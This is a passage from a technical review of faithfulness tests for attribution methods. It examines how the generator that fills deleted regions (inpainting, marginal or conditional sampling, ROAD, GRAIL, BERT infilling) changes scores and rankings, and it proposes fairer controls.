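With convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, the older tests rank SmoothGrad first, while Stratified Inpainting ranks GradCAM or FullGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered maps benefited from out-of-distribution effects, because scattered black or blurred pixels disrupt a classifier's predictions wherever they fall. They show photographs in which replacing the pixels SmoothGrad highlighted changed the prediction in the older tests, but inpainting them didn't switch it to the runner-up class.

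That explanation is plausible, but the generator could also explain the result. Stable Diffusion has trouble filling isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues group them into patches. Without this step, their results got worse, especially for convolutional networks. Even with grouping, a map can select patches scattered across the photograph, and it is hard to paint a crab in 60 separate squares. Suppose Stable Diffusion paints a recognisable crab in 80% of solid holes and 40% of scattered ones, and the classifier switches in 70% of the cases where a crab appears. The solid map would succeed 56% of the time and the scattered map 28%, even though the classifier responds to the crabs the same way in both cases.

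The comparison with random maps has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues rescaled each test's results so that the scores of the attribution methods ran from 0 to 1, and measured how far the average method lay from a random choice of pixels:

| Removal rule | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
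| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stratified Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Stratified Inpainting separates random maps best on the three convolutional networks, while blur does slightly better on ViT-B/16. But random maps are scattered, so Stable Diffusion would have trouble filling them in even if the classifier relied equally on every part of the photograph. The largest value, 0.69, comes from an AlexNet that only distinguishes cats from dogs, which Stable Diffusion draws well. With two classes, every changed prediction goes to the runner-up, so the ban on unrelated classes can't explain the gain. The gain must come from the fills or from the weighting that Cohen and colleagues add to each success.

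A fairer control would move the tested map's mask elsewhere in the photograph without changing its shape. If the classifier switched to "crab" just as often, the tester would have learned little from the mask's original position. A person or a separate model could also check whether each filled hole contains a recognisable crab, so that the tester could compare heat maps only on the fills that do.

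### A weight from the method under test

Each success gets a weight between 0 and 1. To set it, Cohen and colleagues apply the same attribution method to the filled image and find the pixels that now most strongly support the runner-up. The weight is the share of these pixels that lie in the filled region or already ranked high for the runner-up in the original photograph. If the classifier switched to "crab" because of the new crab, the pixels that most strongly support "crab" should lie on it.

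The attribution method being tested therefore partly determines its own score. A map that always highlights the centre of the image, whatever the classifier does, would get the full weight of 1 for every success, because its top pixels never change. A more faithful map could get a lower weight if the new crab made the classifier rely on an unchanged part of the background. The attribution methods' scores were closer together without the weighting. Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to keep it, but wider gaps between scores help only if the methods are ranked in the right order.

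They also tried the classifier's tenth choice instead of its second. The results became slightly less stable, but random maps remained distinct and the leading methods stayed the same. They think the second choice is usually more like the original class and so easier for Stable Diffusion to paint. Changing the target class therefore affects the generator's task as well as the test of the classifier.

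Their last piece of evidence is a study with 22 participants. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, they took 10 photographs for each older test where that test and Stratified Inpainting ranked different heat maps higher. Participants saw both maps and chose the one that better matched the photograph and the predicted class. In 656 responses, participants overwhelmingly chose the map that Stratified Inpainting ranked higher, and they agreed closely with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is complete agreement).

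Cohen and colleagues read this as a sign of both faithfulness and plausibility. The participants could judge only plausibility, and the maps they preferred may have scored well on the test for the same reason. A solid patch over the goldfish looks like a good explanation to a person, and it gives Stable Diffusion a convenient place to paint a crab. If the classifier relied on scattered details of the gravel, people could prefer the wrong map and the test could still score it highly.

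## Sampling the fill without looking at the context

FUD and Stratified Inpainting both show the generator the retained part of the image and then steer the fill. Another remedy is to hide the retained part, so that the generator has nothing to reconstruct the evidence from. Researchers call such a fill unconditional, but they use that word for three different things:

- **A draw from the feature's overall distribution.** To replace one patient's blood pressure, the tester picks a value from all the patients in the dataset, whatever this patient's age or weight.
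- **A region cut from another sample.** The tester takes the same rectangle from a different photograph, or from one that a generator made independently, and pastes it into the hole.
- **A generator that takes no class label.** Diffusion researchers call such a model unconditional even when it sees every retained pixel, as FUD's generator does.

A generator that isn't given the class label can still reconstruct the deleted region from the context. Draws from the overall distribution and pasted regions prevent this, because neither depends on what remains in the picture.

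Pasting in a region from another photograph and drawing each pixel separately are both forms of marginal sampling, but they differ when the hole contains several features. A pasted region is consistent within itself, so an eye comes with the surrounding part of the face. Drawing each pixel separately fills the hole with coloured static.

### Removal as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with a causal argument. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers someone enters into the algorithm, and argue that only the numbers cause the model's output. A person's weight and BMI depend on each other, but the two input fields don't, since anyone running the model can change one without changing the other.

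Causal inference separates observing a value from setting it. If we observe a high BMI, a high weight becomes more likely. If we type a high BMI into the field, the weight field stays as it was. The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the second case. When the tester sets the retained inputs to their observed values and leaves the others to vary as usual, the average output is

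E[f | do(X_R = x_R)] = E[f(x_R, X_S)], with X_S drawn without regard to x_R.

Marginal sampling draws the fill without looking at the context. The removed features keep their dependence on each other, so the formula requires drawing whole regions rather than drawing each pixel separately. The method doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world.

Rozenfeld (2024) argues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that if a tester fixes X1 and the generator adjusts X2 to fit, the calculation treats X1 as a cause of X2. If the tester fixes X2 instead, the calculation treats X2 as a cause of X1. For two features, Rozenfeld shows that the conditional Shapley value is the average of the values under these two assumptions. The data contain only a correlation, which supports neither assumption.

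An example with continuous inputs shows how far the two rules can diverge. Suppose a model returns f = 3·X1, and that X1 and X2 follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. Both are 2 for the input under test, so the output is 6. The tester deletes X1:

- Marginal sampling draws X1 from its overall distribution, which has a mean of 0. The average output is 0, and the drop is 6.
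- Conditional infilling uses X2 = 2. The draws for X1 then have a mean of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The average output is 5.4, and the drop is 0.6.

The smaller, conditional drop is also harder to measure. With ten fills, the standard error is about 16% of the marginal drop and 69% of the conditional drop.

For other inputs, the marginal drop is 3·x1 and the conditional drop is 3·(x1 − 0.9·x2). The conditional drop therefore measures how far X1 is from its predicted value given X2. If X2 were −2 instead of 2, the conditional drop would be 11.4, although the model does not use X2. In the original case, Rozenfeld's formula for two correlated inputs gives conditional Shapley values of 3.3 for X1 and 2.7 for X2, compared with marginal values of 6 and 0.

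Marginal sampling can also miss a feature that the model uses. If X1 is 0, its average, the marginal drop is 0 even though the model uses only X1. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they want to explain why an output differs from the average output, and a feature at its average value doesn't contribute to that difference. A deletion test has a different purpose, so for it this is a real weakness. The tester could still detect the dependence from how widely the output varies from fill to fill.

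Janzing and colleagues also tested the two rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings. They defined the correct attribution as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones. But for a linear model that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiment couldn't have favoured the conditional rule.

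### The objection from impossible inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that marginal sampling combines parts of different examples and runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. If the tester keeps the licence and redraws the age, some of the resulting inputs describe licence holders under 16.

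Such inputs can make up most of the sample. In the normal example, about 69% of the marginal draws for X1 lie more than three standard deviations from the value that X2 predicts. A linear model treats them like any other input, but a neural network that was not trained on anything similar may give erratic outputs. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem that better data or better extrapolation could at least partly solve. But when a classifier is already in use, the tester can't change the data it was trained on or how it extrapolates.

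Frye and colleagues built an experiment in which they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features lay close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the outliers, the first five features lay close to the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a common outlier detector, classified every point correctly.

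The correct explanation for an outlier is its first five features. With marginal sampling, the Shapley values did not rank those five highest in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Marginal sampling did badly because splicing features from different points creates outliers. If the retained features are near 0 and the fill comes from a point near 1, the detector correctly flags the mismatch.

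The same set-up shows what would happen in a deletion test. Take an outlier whose first five features are near 0 and whose other features are near 1. Suppose the detector gives outliers a score of 1 and normal points 0, and flags any mixture of zeros and ones. When the tester deletes the first five features, the score falls as follows:

| Source of the five new values | Fills that look normal | Drop in outlier score |
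|---|---|---|
| Conditional infilling | 99% | 0.99 |
| One other sample | 50% | 0.50 |
| A separate draw for each feature | 3% | 0.03 |

The conditional rule is clearly the best here because the evidence is a mismatch between the removed part and the rest, and conditional infilling eliminates that evidence by repairing the mismatch. When the evidence lies in the removed part alone, as in f = 3·X1, conditional infilling restores it instead. A tester seldom knows in advance which kind of evidence a classifier uses.

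Frye and colleagues also object that marginal sampling can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted a copy using a penalty for any dependence on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero in the adjusted model, while the conditional values were similar for both models.

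If other inputs reveal a person's sex, a model can use them instead and make nearly the same predictions. The conditional values show this indirect dependence, as they did with BMI in the health survey, but a deletion test should give sex a value of zero.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional sampling are both legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. Marginal sampling is true to the model because it credits only inputs that the model uses, while conditional sampling is true to the data because it shares credit among features that carry the same information.

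For the first case, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and recorded how the predicted risk changed. It fell much further when they ranked by marginal Shapley values. This follows from the set-up, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value. Still, the result reflects a real concern for applicants, who gain nothing by changing a feature the model doesn't use. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* points out that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

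The other application is biological discovery. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that keeps a few features and drops the rest, including some that matter but are correlated with a feature it kept. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to these dropped genes and recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did. When the team switched to an Elastic Net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal values worked about as well. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even a researcher who cares about the data may do better to change the model than the removal rule.

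Frye and colleagues prove that, for a perfect classifier, the conditional average equals the probability of the class given the retained features alone, which clarifies what "true to the data" means. To test this on a real model, they trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten. The original forest's conditional Shapley values agreed with values calculated from the accuracy of the new forests.

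Conditional infilling can therefore approximate the result of retraining without training anything new. It also has the same drawback as ROAR, which is that it shows what a new classifier could learn.

Chen and colleagues think most explanations should be true to the model, and a deletion test is clearly one of those. The tester therefore knows which question to ask, but still has to answer it using spliced inputs. Two other rules are meant to make the fills less strange without giving the generator the whole context.

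### Averages of neighbouring pixels

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test called ROAD, short for "remove and debias". ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, so it needs no trained generator. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four at the corners get 1/12 each. Where missing pixels touch, ROAD solves for their values together. It then adds a little random noise.

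Rong and colleagues wanted to hide the shape of the hole because it can reveal the class. If a heat map marks an object on the left, the hole is on the left too, and a retrained classifier can learn from its position. To measure how much the masks reveal, they trained a classifier on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with about 85% for a classifier given the full photographs.

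They then trained a small network to tell filled pixels from original ones. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour and many more with ROAD's fill. A GAN's fills were the hardest to spot.

That seems to favour the GAN, but a fill that restored the original exactly would be impossible to spot. The next table shows the original classifier's accuracy after half the pixels had gone, with heat maps from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients:

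| Fill | Most important half removed | Least important half removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 14.7% | 57.6% | 42.9 |
| ROAD | 45.6% | 81.0% | 35.3 |
| GAN | 66.6% | 77.5% | 10.9 |

With the GAN, which half the tester removes makes relatively little difference, probably because the GAN restores much of the missing evidence from the other half. When only 10% of the pixels remained, its lead over ROAD nearly disappeared (25.5% against 24.6%). This fits that explanation, although Rong and colleagues also saw artifacts in the GAN's fills at that level. The constant colour shows the widest gap between removing the important half and removing the unimportant half, but it damages accuracy badly in both cases, so part of its effect comes from the strangeness of the images.

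ROAD's images seem closer to the classifier's training data. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 with a constant-colour fill and 0.84 with ROAD, so they recommend skipping the retraining.

The rule still uses context, however. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, almost the same as the correlation between X1 and X2 in the normal example. If the tester filled X1 by copying its neighbour, the new value would be 2 and the drop would be zero, even less than with conditional infilling. ROAD restores isolated missing pixels from their neighbours in much the same way. In a large solid hole, the fill is less realistic because ROAD can't redraw an eye or a fin, but it still spreads the surrounding colours inward, and an orange smear may be enough to keep some of the score for "goldfish".

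### Drawing the features first and then the signal

Marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors, so that a tester could change one without creating an impossible input. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, take a step in this direction for time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Their method, also called GRAIL, divides a heartbeat into named regions, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike in the middle. To remove a region, it does the following:

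1. It describes the region with a few features, such as its average level, its slope, and the height and position of its peak.
2. It draws a new value for each feature from a reference set of recordings, ignoring the rest of this heartbeat.
3. It generates a signal with those values, using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves.
4. It runs the classifier on the result and averages the output over many draws.

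The generator can't use the rest of the heartbeat to infer what kind of spike is missing, but the fill should still look like part of a real recording. To make the curve join up smoothly, the generator is given eight measurements on each side of the hole, out of 288 in a heartbeat. Those measurements could bring some of the deleted evidence back into the fill. In one example from Menadjiev and colleagues, the strongest reason for calling a beat abnormal was the raised level of its QRS complex. If the signal next to the hole is raised too, the generator will pull the ends of the fill towards that level.

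GRAIL also draws each feature separately, so a region can combine a slope and a peak that rarely occur together. And the Gaussian process may not produce curves in the right proportions. Menadjiev and colleagues compared its uncertainty estimates with real signals and found distances of 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is a perfect match.

By default, the reference set contains only recordings labelled normal. The score then measures the effect of a departure from normal, as it did with the generator trained on healthy tissue. Menadjiev and colleagues compared this default with four alternatives on synthetic signals and two sets of ECGs. They measured the rank correlation between the importance GRAIL gave to each part and the change in the classifier's output when they regenerated that part:

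| Reference for the new values | Synthetic | ECG | LUDB (ECG with age and sex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings (marginal) | 0.636 | 0.684 | 0.613 |
| Normal recordings | 0.620 | 0.694 | 0.628 |
| The input's own class | 0.626 | 0.696 | 0.607 |
| A contrasting class | 0.638 | 0.669 | 0.617 |
| Conditional on retained features | 0.636 | 0.684 | 0.613 |

The differences are about as large as those between random seeds. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that the reference changes what an explanation means but hardly affects its measured faithfulness.

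Drawing the fill from the input's own class deliberately restores typical evidence for that class, yet the scores are as high as the others. This suggests that the measure can't detect restored evidence. A rank correlation stays the same if every drop shrinks in proportion, and the measure relies on regenerated fills.

The marginal and conditional scores are identical because GRAIL's conditional option uses only the retained features of the same region. When GRAIL scores a whole region, it removes all of that region's features together, so there is nothing left to condition on and it falls back on the marginal draw. Menadjiev and colleagues first attributed the match to weak correlations between features, but dropped that explanation when the scores also matched on ECGs, where the strongest correlations were about three times as high as in the synthetic data. The match doesn't show that context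 is harmless, because the comparison doesn't include a generator conditioned on the rest of the heartbeat, which could behave very differently.

### Evidence that returns by luck

A fill that ignores the context can still contain the class under test. If the tester pastes in regions from randomly chosen photographs, the chance that a photograph shows the same class equals that class's share of the dataset. That chance is 0.1% with 1,000 equally common classes and 50% with two, which is why marginal sampling restored X1 half the time in the two-variable example.

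A random fill may contain a goldfish by chance, but this distorts a comparison of heat maps less than reconstruction does, because the chance doesn't depend on which pixels remain. An inpainter restores a goldfish more often when the holes are scattered than when there is one solid hole. The tester can also estimate how often a random fill will contain a goldfish by counting classes in the dataset. However, pasted regions have visible edges, and scattered holes have more of them, so the shape of the map can still affect the score.

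The tester could avoid lucky draws by excluding photographs of goldfish from the pool. The score would then compare the original image with images of other classes rather than with a typical image, which is reasonable if the tester says so. But most regions pasted from a varied collection already contain parts of other objects, and excluding goldfish would make this slightly more common. As with Stratified Inpainting, a crab added to empty water may lower the score for "goldfish" and make the water seem important.

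Suppose random patches lower the score by 0.3 on average when they cover water and by 0.8 when they cover the fish. Much of the 0.8 may come from the new objects in the patches rather than the missing fish. Pasting the same patches into several other parts of the photograph would show how large a drop they cause by themselves.

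## How the choice of generator changes which explanation wins

What fills the deleted region affects how far a classifier's score falls, and it often changes how attribution methods rank against each other. A method tends to do best when the test removes evidence the same way the method does.

### Text tests that share a generator with the method

Input marginalization is the clearest case. It uses BERT to replace words, and Kim and colleagues judged it with a deletion test that does the same. Pham and colleagues reran this test alongside an ordinary one that leaves the words out. They also included plain deletion among the methods they compared. The table shows areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The two middle methods replace each word with a fixed token.

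| Dataset | What the test does with removed words | Input marginalization | Padding token | "Unknown" token | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | BERT replaces them | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| e-SNLI | leaves them out | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| SST-2 | BERT replaces them | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| SST-2 | leaves them out | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |

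Input marginalization ranks first on both datasets when BERT fills the gaps. When the test leaves the words out instead, plain deletion ranks first and input marginalization ranks last on both. The classifiers and heat maps are the same in both tests.

The bias runs in both directions because of the first step in each test. Plain deletion ranks words by how far the score falls when each one is deleted. An ordinary deletion test begins by deleting the top-ranked word and recording the new score, so no other ranking can produce a lower score at that step with any classifier. Input marginalization has nearly the same advantage in the BERT test, although it averages over ten possible words and the test inserts only BERT's most probable word. The advantage isn't guaranteed at later steps, because several words are missing by then. But the test stops after 20% of the words, which is about four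 words in a typical SST sentence, so the first step has a large effect on the result.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.90 and responds to changes in two of its words as follows:

| Word | Score without it | Score when BERT replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| "stepping" | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| "good" | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Plain deletion ranks "stepping" first, and input marginalization ranks "good" first. After one step, plain deletion leads 0.40 to 0.60 on the ordinary test, and input marginalization leads 0.50 to 0.88 on the BERT test. Both methods have measured the classifier correctly, and each leads on the test that repeats its own measurement.

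In the real results, the bias is larger in one direction than the other. On e-SNLI, plain deletion wins the ordinary test by 0.14 and loses the BERT test by 0.05. The larger win doesn't make plain deletion the better method overall, because BERT puts many of the removed words back, which shrinks the gaps between all the methods' scores.

Pham and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with RoBERTa as the generator. Plain deletion again did better on the ordinary test (0.4416 against 0.4981), and input marginalization again did better on the infilled one (0.4798 against 0.4998), so the reversal isn't specific to BERT. However, the repeat must have changed something besides the generator, possibly the classifier, because plain deletion's area in the ordinary test rose from 0.4241 to 0.4416, and that score doesn't involve a generator.

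They argue that insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness must have the same bias in principle, though they didn't measure it. Retraining the classifier reduces the problem but may not remove it. Under ROAR, plain deletion had one significant win, in the version of the test that deletes words. With six comparisons and a p-value of 0.037, that win could be chance.

This kind of bias can arise without a generator. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adds a correction for unfamiliar inputs to both the attribution method RISE and the deletion test, and calls the results RISE+ and Deletion+. On ResNet-50, RISE+ improves on RISE by 14% under the ordinary test and by 25% under Deletion+. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the areas under the deletion curve are smaller with Deletion+. In absolute terms, the improvement is 0.057 under the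 ordinary test and 0.064 under Deletion+. On VGG16, the corresponding improvements are 0.026 and 0.041, so the matching test helps RISE+ noticeably there.

### Image maps made with different generators

Chang and colleagues used the same GAN to make heat maps and to fill the gaps in the deletion test. They defended this by arguing that two other context-based fills, the VAE and an average of the retained pixels in a 15-by-15 window, also produced better maps than the simpler fills. But all three fills use the surrounding pixels, so a test that does the same may favour all of them, which weakens the defence. A second test that filled the gaps with grey would have helped to show whether the maps were better or only suited the test's way of filling gaps.

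They also measured how much of each map lay outside a hand-drawn box around the object in 1,971 photographs, and the maps made with the GAN had the least outside. This measurement doesn't depend on a fill, but it tests only whether the maps are plausible.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, trained a network called PatchSampler to predict an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the 24-by-24 square around it. To score a patch, they drew eight replacements, averaged the classifier's probabilities for the class, and took the logarithm of the original probability divided by this average. They then ran deletion tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, filling the gaps once with grey and once with the same GAN that Chang and colleagues used.

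Their maps had the lowest average area in both tests. When they remade the maps with other fills, black, noise, the average colour of the patch and a conditional Gaussian (a simple bell-shaped distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels) all did worse than PatchSampler. The GAN came close, but its areas were slightly higher than PatchSampler's even when the same GAN filled the gaps in the test, so using the same generator for the maps and the test doesn't guarantee the lowest area. Yi and colleagues attribute the GAN's result to its single fixed fill, which doesn't allow averaging over alternatives. Another possible reason is that PatchSampler uses only a small square of the image, so it can continue a texture but is unlikely to reconstruct the missing part of an animal.

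One of their photographs shows why the Gaussian did badly. The classifier gave "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, a probability of 0.44. Gaussian samples over part of the background lowered this to 0.16, while samples over the bird lowered it only to 0.19. A map made from these samples doesn't separate the bird from the background. The deletion area for that photograph was 0.007 with the Gaussian and 0.002 with PatchSampler. Both are so close to zero that the average over 5,000 photographs is much better evidence.

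Yi and colleagues score patches instead of pixels because a part of the image gets a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict, and single pixels are very easy to predict from their neighbours. The patch size therefore controls how much evidence the generator can restore. They use 8 by 8 patches throughout but say that the most useful size differs between images and suggest trying several, which amounts to adjusting the generator's task until the map looks right.

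PatchSampler's proponents anticipate the objection that explaining one black box with another makes an explanation less trustworthy, and they answer that anyone can inspect its samples. Inspection would show that the Gaussian's samples are coloured static, but it would not show whether a generator produces believable samples in the wrong proportions.

### GRAIL under two removal rules

Menadjiev and colleagues score every method twice. One test regenerates a region with GRAIL's own Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve to match a few sampled features. The other splices in a replacement without fitting it to the rest of the signal. The score is again the rank correlation between a region's importance and the change in output when the test removes it, so higher is better. They compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six datasets:

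| Dataset | GRAIL, regenerated | Best of the others, regenerated | GRAIL, spliced | Best of the others, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic signals with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB heartbeats | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
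| Chip-making sensor | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beats all twelve other methods on every dataset when its own generator is used to remove regions. With splicing, at least one other method beats it on each dataset. The reversal is most extreme on the synthetic signals, where GRAIL ranks first under regeneration and last under splicing. All twelve other methods have negative scores there under regeneration, so the regions they rank as important tend to be the ones whose regeneration changes the output least.

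Menadjiev and colleagues call this problem "teaching to the test". They describe the splicing rule as neutral, but it favours most of the other methods, which also remove evidence by splicing or by inserting an average. The same argument applies to GRAIL's lead under regeneration, so neither column is neutral.

The GRAIL paper offers the ECG results as evidence that GRAIL's lead is genuine. It singles out two rivals, C-SHAP and GS-SHAP, which also compute Shapley values over groups of measurements. Under regeneration, GRAIL leads C-SHAP by about 0.17 and GS-SHAP by about 0.375. Under splicing, it is 0.028 behind C-SHAP and 0.039 ahead of GS-SHAP. The paper fairly treats these two splicing results as roughly level, but eight of the twelve methods score higher than GRAIL on ECG under splicing. The scores therefore don't support the claim in the paper's overview that GRAIL still wins on real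 data under its competitors' own rule.

The LUDB heartbeats are the most reassuring case. GRAIL's two scores, 0.657 and 0.535, are close, and the best other method beats it by only 0.076 under splicing. But the comparison used only 20 heartbeats.

Sharing a removal rule with the test isn't always enough for a method to score well. In a further experiment, the team trained a small network to predict attributions in one pass, to save time. The first version learned from spliced signals and scored −0.183 on synthetic data when the test used regeneration. Suspecting the mismatch between training and testing, the team trained a second version on regenerated signals, but it scored −0.195. On the synthetic signals with extra variables, the first version scored 0.003 and the second scored 0.014. A shared rule seems to help only when the method actually measures how the classifier responds to that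 rule.

### Changing the generator behind GRAIL

Since GRAIL's generator is a replaceable part, Menadjiev and colleagues could swap the Gaussian process for a VAE and then for a diffusion model. They did this on the synthetic signals, with fewer or different examples from those in the main comparison:

| Generator | Regenerated | Spliced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.662 | −0.092 | 0.754 |
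| VAE | 0.610 | 0.335 | 0.275 |
| Diffusion model | 0.430 | 0.439 | −0.009 |

With the diffusion model, the two rules give almost the same score. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a more expressive generator produces fills that resemble spliced ones. They warn that such a generator can raise measured faithfulness while weakening the contrast between the two rules that makes the score under regeneration meaningful. In their results, however, only the score under splicing rises.

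The falling scores in the "regenerated" column are harder to interpret. The diffusion model ran with an eighth as many random orderings as the others because it is slow, so 0.430 may be too low. It is also unclear whether the test used the same generator as the map each time. If the test always used the Gaussian process, the maps made with the VAE and the diffusion model lost the advantage of sharing a generator with the test. If the test's generator changed with the map's, the three scores come from three different tests. In either case, the scores don't show which generator gives the most faithful map.

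The convergence may not be a defect of the learned generators, because a spliced region is a piece of a real signal, and a generator that has learned what real regions look like should produce something similar. The Gaussian process may then differ so widely mostly because it produces smooth curves, which are a poor match for the independent random noise in the background of the synthetic signals. One measure of the distance between regenerated and real regions was 2.24 for these signals and 0.36 for ECGs. Menadjiev and colleagues point out that GRAIL's large advantage on the synthetic signals therefore comes from the data its generator fits worst.

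The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates match real signals poorly and are worst on the synthetic data. The distance used to measure this is the largest gap between the share of measurements that should fall below some point in the predicted range and the share that does. It was 0.23 to 0.27 on ECGs and 0.39 to 0.40 on synthetic signals, where 0.40 means a gap of 40 percentage points.

GRAIL's faithfulness scores were high despite this, so Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that a good faithfulness score is weak evidence of a good generator. They could run the check only on the Gaussian process, because the VAE and the diffusion model, which produce the most realistic fills, don't provide probabilities that can be calculated directly.

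Smaller changes to the generator have less effect. The kernel of a Gaussian process determines how smooth its curves are. Across four kernels, GRAIL's score on ECGs under regeneration ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, and GRAIL beat the other methods in that comparison with every kernel. On the engine data, a rougher kernel lowered GRAIL's score from 0.864 to 0.790.

### Forty test set-ups and one ranking

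In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured how often the winning explanation changes in image tests. They combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups. The fills were the average colour, a piece of a random training photograph, a colour sampled from the photograph itself, an older inpainting algorithm and a diffusion inpainter. In each set-up, they ranked six attribution methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs.

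Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In the second test, a good map keeps the score high for longer. The paper's example compares Integrated Gradients with two other common methods, saliency, which measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network's layers.

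| Fill | Patches removed first | Winner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of a training photograph | most important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Piece of a training photograph | least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainter | most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainter | least important | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |

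Replacing pasted pieces with diffusion fills moves Integrated Gradients from first place to last in the deletion test and from last to first in the reversed test.

Blücher and colleagues explain the pattern by the area under the curve that a random map gets. Suppose it is 0.2, because pasted pieces quickly confuse the classifier. A good map can then beat the random one by at most 0.2 in a deletion test, but by up to 0.8 in the reversed test. If diffusion fills raise the random map's area to 0.6, those limits become 0.6 and 0.4. In their data, as the random map's area rose, the methods' scores differed more in the deletion test (a correlation of 0.88) and less in the reversed one (−0.92). Where the random map's area was lowest, it even beat established methods in both tests.

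Their remedy is the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, which subtracts one area from the other:

SRG = area with the least important removed first − area with the most important removed first

The random map's area cancels out in SRG, so a random map scores zero under any fill. SRG produced only 7 rankings across the 40 set-ups, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the set-ups was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided tests measured relative to the random map.

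SRG is a clear improvement for ranking methods, but it doesn't remove the generator's effect on the score. In the two-variable example, the right map's SRG is the gap between the right and wrong orderings, and this gap is one-twentieth as large with conditional infilling as with the zero mask.

The same example shows that the limits based on the random map can mislead. With conditional infilling, the right map beats the random map by only about 0.01 in the deletion test, although the random map's area of about 0.86 should leave ample room for a good map to do better. The margin is small because the generator keeps the score high after the tester removes the evidence.

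This also makes the random map's area a doubtful measure of quality. Blücher and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the classifier's output on the filled images is reliable, and diffusion fills score highest. But a generator that put every removed object back would score even higher. They also found that diffusion fills do better when the patches are small, which is when the missing content is easiest to infer from its surroundings.

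They have one good argument against this suspicion. A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches, and a tester can leave some out, so nothing has to fill the gap. The transformer's scores and internal activations with missing patches closely matched those with diffusion fills. If the inpainter had restored much more than the transformer could infer from the remaining patches, the filled images should have scored higher. But the match is an average over randomly chosen patches, so restored objects in some photographs could have offset misleading new ones in others.

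The best fill also depends on the classifier. The ResNet-50 version trained with heavily altered images stayed confident when large areas were filled with a constant colour, but the standard version did not. A constant fill may therefore work well enough for one network and badly for another with the same architecture.

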